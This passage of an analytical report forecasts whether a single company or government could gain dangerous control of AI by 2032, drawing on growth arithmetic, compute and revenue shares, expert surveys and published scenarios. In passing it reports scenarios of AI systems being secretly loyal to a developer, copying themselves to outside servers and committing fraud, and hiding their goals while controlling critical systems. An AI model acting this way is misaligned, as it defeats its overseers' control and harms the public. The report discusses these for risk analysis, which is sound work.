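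| 100-fold | 2.9-fold | 98% |

Each doubling of the leader's output takes half as long as the one before, so the leader gets from 60% to 98% in less than twice the time of its first doubling. Reaching a majority is the slow part. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly do it, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined, so an eightfold rise in that ratio would bring the American share to about 70%. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) draws the same historical comparison and says the administration is laying the groundwork for American AI dominance.

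Britain's rise took generations, however, and a similar rise by 2032 would have to be much faster. Many growth models predict growth of 20% a year or more once AI can do every task, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. If the United States grew 20% a year and everyone else grew 3%, the country would need about seven years to go from a quarter of world output to half. To do so in the five years from 2028 through 2032, it would have to grow about 28% a year from the first year. Most economists expect much slower growth, though Inference Magazine notes that most of them don't account for AI that improves itself.

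Davidson considers several reasons why the plan might fail even for a country with a majority of world output. One is that no country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to reinvent the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, and Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its former level in both the United States and the rest of the world. But the American share of world output would stay the same, and a country growing that fast might accept a brief loss or cut its ties gradually.

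Davidson finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Most factories, machines and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most profitable if it also directed work abroad. It might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots there. If several American companies competed for this business, the Germans might keep most of the gains. Washington could forbid such sales, but that would make American companies poorer.

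A group that had already seized power in Washington might be willing to make that sacrifice. In that case, the group would have gained dangerous control of a government before it dominated the world economy, so economic dominance would not be the cause. Davidson thinks the most likely route is an alliance, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output and restrict chip exports to their rivals. But an alliance of governments is not a single actor, and its members might fear that a majority within it would later do the same to them.

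A leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes unused. Davidson doubts this alone would turn a modest lead into dominance, because each country might claim resources in proportion to its output.

Large gaps between countries could open even if none set out to dominate. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, models what happens if poorer countries adopt advanced AI some years after the leading economies. In its central scenario, their average incomes end up about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that countries without leading AI developers might permanently lose their economic and political leverage.

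### One company outgrowing the rest

Davidson calls it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could economically outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need to monopolise the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's compute. It would also have to gain more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up.

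The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so no company could buy half of it. Davidson supposes that a company acquires $1 trillion of machinery that can build more of itself, and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the machinery doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion by the end. But Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year once AI can match human workers. At that pace, $1 trillion would take nearly nine years to pass $400 trillion, and the rest of the world would be growing too. A company that began in 2028 would get there in 2036 or later.

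Davidson later added that the relevant AI is the much stronger kind that might follow a software intelligence explosion, which would make fast doubling more plausible. But while building an industrial base that could make weapons, the company would also have to keep its own government from intervening.

### How far revenue is from a tenth of world output

OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue extrapolated to a whole year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its actual third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, equivalent to $67 billion a year, according to Dina's *Anthropic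 tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026).

Using Sytsma's round figure of $100 trillion for world output, OpenAI's revenue equals 0.05% of it and Anthropic's 0.08%. OpenAI would have to multiply its revenue by 200 to reach 10%. The time this takes is

years = log(200) ÷ log(yearly growth)

or 7.6 years if revenue doubles each year and 4.8 if it triples. The table gives the dates if world output stood still.

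| Company and yearly growth | 10% of world output | 50% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2-fold | Summer 2034 | Late 2036 |
| OpenAI, 3-fold | Autumn 2031 | Spring 2033 |
| Anthropic, 2-fold | Autumn 2033 | Early 2036 |
| Anthropic, 3-fold | Spring 2031 | Late summer 2032 |

Both companies' revenue has recently grown about threefold or more in a year, but that pace is unlikely to last until one of them earns half the world's income. Anthropic warns in its own filing that its growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). Compute also limits revenue. Even at $75 million of revenue per megawatt, the middle of Patel's forecast for the end of 2027, earning $10 trillion would take 133 GW, more than a third of all the AI compute that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031.

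Revenue is also a poor measure of control. A company's contribution to world output is what remains after it has paid its suppliers, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter that it took in $16.8 billion in revenue. Its customers also keep much of the benefit. Patel suggests that a trading firm such as Jane Street might make three to five times as much from a megawatt of Anthropic's compute as Anthropic does. A company that needs customers also has to please them. Anthropic has committed to spend $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, nearly all of it on computing. That is more than $100 billion a year, which it can't pay without more sales or outside money.

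Revenue can also understate control. Patel expects developers to keep more of their compute once AI earns more by doing research or trading in-house than by serving customers. A company that stopped selling its best AI and used it to gain power would report less revenue while becoming more dangerous.

### More AI workers than people

In an interview with Patel, Dwarkesh thought it very plausible that by the end of the decade a single developer would have more AI workers than there are people on Earth. He estimated that OpenAI had about 10 million AI workers in 2026 and expected the number to grow tenfold a year, because each year compute was growing four- to fivefold and the compute needed for a given ability was falling to a third. At that rate, OpenAI would have 10 billion AI workers in 2029.

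A labour equivalent is the amount of AI that does as much work as one person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5's output in around September 2025 amounted to 7 million labour equivalents, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate combines two methods, both based on the estimated 19 trillion tokens, or word fragments, that OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing each day. The first divides that output by the 240,000 tokens a person gets through in eight hours of thinking at about 380 words a minute, which gives 80 million workers. The second uses the 100,000 to 1 million tokens GPT-5 needed for programming tasks that take people an hour, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. A cruder method, which compares the chips' operations with those of the human brain, gives about 100,000.

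The table shows when each estimate would pass 8.2 billion, roughly the world's population.

| AI workers at OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Growing tenfold a year | Growing threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (brain comparison) | Summer 2030 | 2036 |
| 400,000 (low end) | Early 2030 | Late 2034 |
| 7 million (median) | Autumn 2028 | Early 2032 |
| 300 million (high end) | Early 2027 | Autumn 2028 |

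With tenfold growth, even the lowest starting figure passes the world's population in 2030, so Dwarkesh's arithmetic holds up well. It would fail if growth were much slower, as it might be when developers run short of chips and money.

The bigger problem with the number is that Epoch AI counts workers only for tasks that AI can already do. In November 2026 it gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real work from its own organisation, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Billions of AI workers that can't finish a job unsupervised would need many human supervisors.

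Dwarkesh's claim also doesn't account for who directs the AI workers. Customers direct the ones they rent, so a developer commands only those it keeps for itself, unless the rest are secretly loyal to it. Each extra worker also adds less value than the last. Patel points out that a million new software engineers would push down the price of software engineering, and the ten-billionth would add very little if there were already enough software.

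Dean forecast in 2025 that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute. Multiplying number by speed gives the equivalent of 50 million human workers, but this leaves out the advantage of finishing sooner. One of these AIs could finish in a week a project that would take one person 50 weeks of thinking, which 50 people working in parallel often can't do. A small AI workforce this fast could therefore be far more dangerous than its size suggests.

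### Robots and automated industry

AI workers in a data centre still depend on people to build it, guard it and supply it with power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that robots could eventually take over this work quickly, because they would earn enough to pay for more robots. Even without outside investment, their effective number might double within months. Fruit flies are very complex and multiply much faster than that. But the essay does not confidently predict such growth, because robot production could face delays that fruit flies don't, such as waiting for planning permission.

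The number of robots in 2032 depends heavily on how quickly it doubles. If the world had a million general-purpose robots at the end of 2028 and the number doubled every year, it would have 16 million four years later, still far fewer than the billions of human workers. If the number doubled every four months, it would have about 4 billion.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a reason to expect a long delay before computers take over physical work. In its example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of mental work, because a robot has to sense and react to the world in real time. Computers take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. However, compute in the example grows by only about 22% a year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, like recent sales of AI chips, the same formula would give two and a half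 years for mental work and 20 for physical work. The ten-million-fold difference is also an assumption. If it were a thousandfold, physical work would follow about seven and a half years after mental work at that faster growth rate.

So even if AI could do all mental work by 2028, industry could be fully automated by the end of 2032 only if physical tasks were much easier than this example assumes or methods for controlling robots became much better. AI researchers might well find such methods, but the robots would still need factories, motors and batteries.

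### Automated armies and governments

An actor could rule by force without automating the whole economy if it had enough automated forces to defeat or deter the people who might resist. This could take far fewer robots than running a country's farms and factories, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.

80,000 Hours describes much the same routes to a coup as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, including secret loyalties and hacking, but doesn't say when armies will be automated enough for any of them to work. In 2026 the Department of War tried to remove Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, which suggests that the American military wants the option, though not that it is close to having an automated army.

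Even a successful coup would leave its leaders dependent on people for fuel, repairs and food. They might be able to force those people to work, as dictatorships do now, but today's dictators need soldiers and police who are willing to carry out their orders. Automated forces would remove that check long before robots could replace all the other workers.

Taxes give citizens a more peaceful kind of leverage over their government, which has a financial reason to keep them healthy and productive because their work funds it. In the scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI companies provide most of the American government's tax revenue by 2032. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about $130 billion a year. Even if the government took all of it, that would be under 3% of the roughly $5 trillion it collects.

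### What would have to happen by 2032

Among these authors, Dwarkesh comes closest to a dated forecast of either threshold, but his forecast is about how many AI workers there will be, not what they will control. In the same interview, he expected the world economy to double every year eventually, though not within five years. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, the American economy triples by 2035 while other countries stagnate. That would raise the United States from a quarter of world output to about half, reaching Davidson's threshold three years after the deadline.

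For one company or government to gain economic dominance by the end of 2032, AI would probably have to take over nearly all mental work by about 2028, and the number of robots would have to double every few months soon afterwards. The leader would also have to stay ahead of its rivals without any government stepping in to break up its lead. Davidson thinks the number of robots probably won't double that fast immediately after AI matches human workers, and the other conditions are uncertain too. Building an automated force strong enough to keep a government in power against its people's wishes would require much less, so partial independence from human cooperation is more plausible by 2032 than economic dominance.

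## What expert surveys and published scenarios expect

Two large surveys have asked experts about the concentration of AI, but neither asked how likely one company or government is to gain dangerous control of it. In one, foreign-policy experts split almost evenly over whether a few actors or dozens would be able to build the most capable AI in 2035. In the other, specialists in AI risk gave an 18% chance of catastrophic harm from concentrated power by 2030. Published scenarios range from one American company being several months ahead of everyone else to a market where many companies and countries compete.

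### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

In a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey that collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, 46% of respondents expected frontier AI to be concentrated by 2035 and 54% expected it to be diffused. They answered on a slider that ran from two or three actors able to build frontier AI to dozens. Brandt and Segal describe the 46% as expecting two or three actors, but the figure apparently counts everyone on that half of the slider, so it could include someone who expected six or seven.

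Most answers were near one end of the 100-point scale or the other, and only 10% of respondents chose a point between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may have disagreed about whether larger models will keep getting better, or about what counts as diffusion. If they defined diffusion differently, part of the split is only about the meaning of the word.

Every age group was divided, but the narrow majority for diffusion came from respondents aged 65 or older, the largest group. Even among those aged 50 to 64, 53% expected concentration. The share expecting concentration would have been 49% if the three main age groups had counted equally, and 57% without the oldest group.

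Among the respondents, 73% called themselves familiar with international relations, but only 39% with technical developments in AI, and 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science research. About 84% were based in North America. So their answers are better evidence of what American foreign-policy circles expect than of how AI will develop.

A separate question in CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, was closer to the issue of dominance. It offered several scenarios for 2035, including American dominance with China far behind and the reverse. Brandt and Segal's article doesn't give the results, and even if the United States led, rival companies could share that lead.

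Other answers are relevant to what might limit the power of a leading company or government. More than 80% of respondents expected international AI rules to be closer to fragmented than to coherent in 2035, and only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. Nearly 70% thought AI companies would gain more political leverage than any other kind of non-state actor, such as armed groups or civil society. Because that question covered only non-state actors, it doesn't show that respondents expected companies to become stronger than states.

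### What would change the respondents' answers

CFR also asked how seven events would change the number of actors able to build frontier AI if they happened within three years.

| Event | Share of respondents and the effect they expected |
|---|---|
| A government nationalises a leading developer | Over 60%, more concentration |
| A serious AI accident | Over 60%, more concentration |
| A conflict between the United States and China | 53%, more concentration |
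| A binding international treaty | 43%, more concentration |
| An open model matches the best closed ones | Over 65%, more diffusion |
| Poorer countries pool compute and train their own frontier models | Over 65%, more diffusion |
| Large protests against AI | 54%, little effect |

If a government nationalised one developer and left the rest alone, the number of actors able to build frontier AI would stay the same. In their answers about nationalisation, respondents may have assumed that the government would also restrict that developer's rivals or merge them into it.

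The result for a treaty surprised Brandt and Segal. They suggest that respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control, which aims to keep the number of armed states small. An AI treaty could likewise stop any one developer from pulling ahead while keeping newcomers from joining the leaders.

These figures show which way respondents thought each event would push, but not how likely they thought the events were. The condition for open models is also hard to meet, because a model would have to match the best closed ones, and in early December 2026 the best open model was still about three months behind.

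### The MIT panel's estimate for power centralisation

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

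The experts estimated the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk, but each person rated only the risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new precautions against AI risks, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

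On average, the experts gave an 18% chance that "power centralization" would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if no new precautions were taken. The 95% interval, from 12% to 25%, measures how much that average might have varied with a different sample of experts, not how accurate the experts are.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm without new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
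| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

The experts estimated that practical precautions would cut the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes one participant who explained the difference by saying that the organisations developing AI are "often best positioned to capture its benefits". Before any precautions, the experts considered competition almost as dangerous as centralised power, so they evidently did not think that having several rival developers would make AI safe.

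The 18% is an estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030, which differs from the chance that one actor will gain dangerous control. Harm counted as catastrophic if it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.1% of yearly world output, so an expert could have been thinking of an expensive monopoly that governments would later break up. The study's definition of power centralisation also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which can happen even when AI has many owners. On the other hand, an actor could gain dangerous control by 2030 without yet having done catastrophic harm.

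The experts may also have overestimated the risk. Some volunteered for the study, and Saeri and colleagues note that volunteers for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with strong forecasting records did.

All the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, which avoids the problem of people rating only their own specialities. Of these experts, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

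### Forecasting panels and platforms

Both surveys are already somewhat out of date. The MIT panel finished before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview or fell out with the Department of War, and CFR's survey closed before METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. Nobody knows whether these events changed the respondents' minds.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction. The institute asks the same experts the same questions repeatedly, so it can see whether individuals have changed their views. In surveys that recruit new people each time, the average can change just because different people answered.

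The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question on whether a government will take control of an American AI company, which would be one possible step towards dangerous control. Saeri and colleagues compared their results with another Metaculus question, on whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, but that question isn't about who controls AI. Neither question measures the chance that one actor will cross any of the five thresholds. A question that did would need a measurable test, such as whether, by Epoch AI's estimates, any developer will use more than half of the world's AI compute before 2033.

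### Who leads in the published scenarios

Scenarios can describe a leader in much more detail than a survey can. The table below compares *AI 2027* with three other sets of scenarios. *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is from the AI Futures Project and sets out what its authors think governments should do. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is from the Government Office for Science, and the British government uses it to test its policies.

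| Scenario | Who leads | What gives them the lead | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | One American company, three to nine months ahead of its American rivals | AI that speeds up its own research | 2026 |
| Plan A | No single company; American and Chinese developers work under the same limits | Joint control of chips and open research | Early 2030s |
| Centre for Future Generations, *Plateau* | One company, for four months | A very large training run | 2027 |
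| Centre for Future Generations, *Big AI* | Five American companies | Chips, cloud services, customers and limits on open models | 2027–2028 |
| Centre for Future Generations, *Diplomacy* | A few licensed companies | An international treaty | 2031–2032 |
| Government Office for Science, *Slow Burn* | The United States, narrowly | An earlier lead that China is eroding | 2030 |
| Government Office for Science, *Open Frontier* | Many companies and countries | Open models almost as good as closed ones | 2030 |
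| Government Office for Science, *Take-Off* | The United States, with China close behind | AI that outperforms experts at nearly all mental work | From 2029 |

The *Plateau* and *Diplomacy* rows each describe one of two endings. Few of these scenarios have a single leader, and the lead in *Plateau* is brief. AI 2027 comes closest to describing the danger of one company pulling ahead of the rest.

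### AI 2027's single leader

In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that is good at AI research. AI assistants soon help it improve its algorithms faster than its competitors can. For a time, OpenBrain keeps its best model for its own researchers, so the public sees only older technology.

In the AI 2027 scenario, an American company's security is too weak to keep out foreign intelligence services. If China stole the company's model, its AI research could speed up by nearly 50%. Because DeepCent, China's leading developer, is behind, the Chinese government has the country's AI companies share first their ideas and later their models and computing power, so the American company is competing with a state-organized group.

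Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say that AI 2027 ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Only in the second ending do people gain dangerous control. In the first, the owners of OpenBrain, the leading AI company, do not benefit from its lead.

In late 2026, the leading real AI developers were closer together than OpenBrain and most of its rivals in the scenario, since the typical real lead of about three and a half months is near the bottom of the scenario's range.

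### Plan A's joint control

Plan A begins with a similar race, but the American and Chinese governments agree to slow it down. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in July 2026 and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario, but would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. The project has since brought forward its forecast for full research automation to 2027, so it might now choose an earlier date than 2030.

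The agreement works in stages. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, gives the scenario team's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of all chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

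Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would continue to train models, up to a limit on capability that the United States and China raise at the same time. The companies would publish their research methods, which Kokotajlo expects would let other companies and countries catch up. The two countries would also restrict economic growth, because small differences in growth rates could become decisive. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows 150% a year while China's grows 100%. If they started out equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years.

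Kokotajlo's argument for spreading power is partly about domestic politics. A president cannot easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, but superintelligence could help in a political struggle as well as in a war. He therefore thinks many Americans have reason to support the agreement even if they expect their country to win the race.

Plan A gives only a 5% to 20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. This estimate doesn't establish how likely power is to become concentrated without the plan, since power could also stay divided for other reasons. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow the plan.

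The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes how governments would monitor computing power but has almost nothing on the rules that would bind their decisions about its use. This is a serious weakness in a plan meant to prevent concentration of power, because two governments that jointly controlled nearly all AI chips would have far more compute than any company has today. In a reply below the essay, a defender of the plan argues that it would put frontier AI in the hands of more companies in more countries and let the public see more of what they do.

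A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the scenario doesn't consider that the American government might take over the AI companies, although it would have strong political reasons to do so. If it took them over before reaching an agreement with China, it would enter the negotiations with far more power over AI than it has now.

### Five companies that act together

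The Centre for Future Generations bases its scenarios on two main variables, whether AI research speeds itself up and how concentrated AI development is, with a single dominant actor at one extreme. But even *Big AI*, its scenario of corporate dominance, has five leading companies, three nearly level and two slightly behind.

The two endings of *Big AI* differ in whether customers have an alternative to the American companies. In one, a European company trains a competitive model and weaker open models remain available. In the other, American restrictions have cut off most open models, and the five companies have reportedly agreed not to compete in one another's markets. Two have suspended their European operations. When the other three hint that they may leave too, European governments face severe economic damage.

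The five companies gain their power jointly, by refusing service at the same time, so none of them needs a majority of the world's compute. That power would end if one of them resumed service, and companies with different owners would often have a reason to do so.

In one ending of *Plateau*, the leading company makes a breakthrough with a huge training run, but rivals hire away its researchers and learn its methods. Four months later, another company matches it. The breakthrough does not automate AI research, so the leader cannot use rapidly improving AI to extend its lead.

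In *Diplomacy*, a company's AI copies itself to outside servers and commits fraud, and the public demands controls. In one ending, a treaty in late 2031 requires companies to get licences for the most advanced AI. Only a few companies get them, and people soon worry about those companies' power. The story is a concrete example of what 43% of CFR's respondents expected from a treaty. The Centre for Future Generations' last two scenarios cover geopolitical competition and a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI.

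Some of the scenarios' early details have proved wrong. *Plateau* predicted that AI progress would level off by late 2026, but Anthropic set a new record in November. *Big AI* predicted that Chinese companies would be more than a year behind by early 2027, but the longest recent estimates of the gap are about half that.

### The British government's five futures

The Government Office for Science rates each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how widely developers are spread across companies and countries. In *Slow Burn*, which scores 3 for this spread, a fall in AI companies' market value in 2028 pushes them to compete on price, and China benefits from its factories and energy supply. In *Open Frontier*, which scores 5, customers find that cheap open models are good enough for most work, so the leading companies lose value.

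In both cases AI progress slows after 2028. Two other scenarios, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*, have faster progress and fewer leading developers. This fits the argument that a leader is hardest to catch when progress is fast, but it isn't independent evidence, because the authors chose which combinations to write about.

Of the scenarios, *Take-Off* has the most powerful AI, and the United States controls access to it. The summary doesn't specify whether the government or American companies make the decisions. It also describes AIs that hide their goals and have significant control over critical systems, so whoever appears to be in charge may not actually have control.

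In the fifth scenario, *Augmented Growth*, the economy booms and people keep control of most work. Outside the scenarios, the Government Office for Science makes one general forecast about concentration, which is that a few large companies will continue to dominate frontier AI towards 2030 while less advanced AI becomes cheap and common. This forecast of dominance by a group of companies fits the even split among the leading developers in 2026.

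### Why a vivid scenario is not a probability

The number of scenarios that end in a particular way doesn't show how likely that ending is. For its first set, in 2023, the Government Office for Science started with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes, removed the implausible ones, and had experts vote on the remaining 13 to choose the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 set uses much the same method, with one entirely new theme added to balance risks and opportunities. The office explicitly left estimates of likelihood out of the project, so if two of the five scenarios have few leading developers, that doesn't imply a 40% chance of such a future.

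Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started again many times until the whole story seemed plausible. But a story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before, has only about an 11% chance of coming true.

Dangerous control of AI by one company or government could be much more likely than the specific scenario in AI 2027, because it could happen in many other ways. A company might gain a decisive lead through stolen research, a merger or a rival's bankruptcy, even if AI 2027 includes none of these. A forecaster estimating the probability of such control has to consider all these routes, including ones nobody has written about.

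Scenarios are more useful than survey estimates for showing how a forecast could come true or fail. Readers can't tell from the MIT panel's 18% which company to watch or what it would do first. AI 2027 makes claims that people can check along the way, which later made it possible to compare its predicted pace with actual events.

Scenarios can also reveal gaps in a policy. If a government limited any one company to a quarter of the world's AI compute, the rule might restrain a company like OpenBrain if it bought up its rivals' chips, but the five companies in *Big AI* could each obey it and still threaten Europe together. The rule also wouldn't restrain a government that took control of several companies, unless the limit applied to governments too.

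## Events that would change the forecasts

OpenAI and Anthropic may each hold about a quarter of the world's AI compute by the end of 2028, so if either failed or was sold, one company could end up with close to half. An investment downturn could cause such a failure or sale, though it would also slow AI progress. A war over Taiwan would slow progress more, and it might push a government to merge its leading developers. Cheap Chinese models would make it harder for any American company to pull ahead.

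### An investment downturn

AI companies and their data-centre landlords depend heavily on borrowing, and lenders became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. AI-related borrowers issued $113 billion of debt in June but only $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh expects the planned data centres to go ahead, but more slowly.

Expensive credit hurts financially weaker builders first. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two companies that rent out the same Nvidia chips, but one borrows at 7% and the other at 15%. On a $1 billion loan, the second pays $80 million more in interest each year. The cloud company CoreWeave pays 7% on most of its existing debt because its customers have good credit ratings, but buyers of its ordinary bonds were demanding 15% to 16%.

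OpenAI's revenue has meanwhile levelled off, though two flat months are too little evidence to establish a trend. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that by the end of November revenue was about 20% below the company's plan, and that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. The company expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly and that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

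A general downturn would slow any company's climb towards a majority of compute and delay full research automation. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of software progress rises with the square root of compute. A developer whose compute stayed flat for a year instead of quadrupling would then end the year improving its software half as fast as it otherwise would have. The slowdown would matter much less if it came after AI had automated research, which the AI Futures Project expects in 2027.

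Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a burst bubble might hurt China's AI industry less than America's, because China's draws on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital. The paper also predicts that struggling American companies would turn to military and intelligence work, where government money is more reliable. That would give the American government more leverage over them without a formal takeover.

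### Who would buy the failed data centres

A downturn could also concentrate control by letting the survivors buy their rivals cheaply. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Wheeler compares the AI boom with the American railroad boom and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a bust unless regulators act first. In 1873 the failure of Jay Cooke's bank bankrupted more than 100 railroads and started a five-year depression, according to Tiarsmith's *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (2026). Parekh's figures put peak AI investment at 3.6% of American output, compared with 2.2% for the railroads.

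The hyperscalers are the most likely buyers in an AI bust. An expert interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2025) considered the largest technology companies mostly insulated from a bust, and in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever*, Blakeley (2026) expects them to gain power from it.

Buying bankrupt cloud companies would probably not give any of the five hyperscalers a majority of the world's AI compute. Google owned about 25% at the end of 2025. Owners other than the hyperscalers held 29%, including just over 5% held by Chinese companies. If Google had bought all of that 29% except the Chinese companies' share, it would have had only about 49%, and would have needed to buy from another hyperscaler to pass half.

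The railroad comparison is also weaker for chips than for buildings. Railroads stayed useful after their first owners went bankrupt, but the AI critic Gary Marcus points out in Fortune (2026) that most chips lose value as better ones come out. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, it buys about 2.2 times as much after three years. The buyer of a failed data centre might therefore get more lasting value from its power connection than from its chips.

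A purchased share of the world's compute shrinks faster when everyone else builds faster. If a company buys 10% of the world's compute and the total grows 2.5-fold in a year, the purchase makes up only 4% of the new total. If a slump cuts growth to 1.25-fold, it makes up 8%. A long slump would therefore favour buyers more than a short one.

Whether the government bails out a failing AI developer affects who ends up controlling it. Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, argues that Congress should rule out a taxpayer bailout. Without one, the developer would be more likely to sell itself to a stronger competitor. A bailout might keep it independent or give the government a say in running it.

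### From two leading developers to one

Patel's figures imply that OpenAI and Anthropic will together have 43% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2028 measured in watts, or 53% measured in computing power if chips improve as fast as Patel expects. If each has half of that and OpenAI then fails, Anthropic's share would depend on who got OpenAI's compute, as the table shows.

| What happens to OpenAI's compute | Anthropic's share in watts | Anthropic's share in computing power, with fast chip improvement |
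|---|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps it | 21% | 27% |
| Everyone else takes some, in proportion to what they have | 27% | 36% |
| Anthropic takes half and others take half | 32% | 40% |
| Anthropic takes all of it | 43% | 53% |

Anthropic gets a majority only in the last row, and only if chips improve fast. The results would be the same if Anthropic failed and OpenAI survived. The combined company's share also depends on the date of the merger. A complete merger at the end of 2025 would have given it 18% of the world's computing power. One at the end of 2026 would give it 21% measured in watts, or about a quarter measured in computing power.

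OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, so their owners would largely decide who used them next. Microsoft could keep some for its own products. Owners that borrowed to build data centers would need new customers quickly, and if Patel is right about revenue per megawatt, Anthropic could offer them the most. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Anthropic also raised $81 billion when it went public in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations in a single quarter.

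OpenAI has promised to buy so much compute that it could run into trouble long before it ran out of cash. The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* puts those commitments at $600 billion, more than four times the cash on OpenAI's balance sheet. According to Quartz (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already told colleagues that slow growth could leave it unable to pay for future computing contracts. But OpenAI could renegotiate or cancel some contracts and survive as a smaller company. Its share of compute would then fall, but no single rival would gain all of the share it lost.

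If OpenAI failed, the companies that rent data centres to it would suffer too. When reports in April cast doubt on OpenAI's growth, Oracle's shares fell 7.7% and CoreWeave's fell 7.4%. Anthropic also rents from CoreWeave, so OpenAI's failure might delay some of Anthropic's new data centres.

Losing a competitor would also widen the leader's capability lead. Anthropic was about four months ahead of OpenAI on Epoch AI's index when it released Claude Fable 5.2. Without OpenAI, its nearest American rival would have been Google, about seven months behind. Google may have narrowed that gap since then with Neon, a well-received model it released in late November. Google and other rivals could also hire OpenAI's researchers and learn what they knew.

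### A war or blockade over Taiwan

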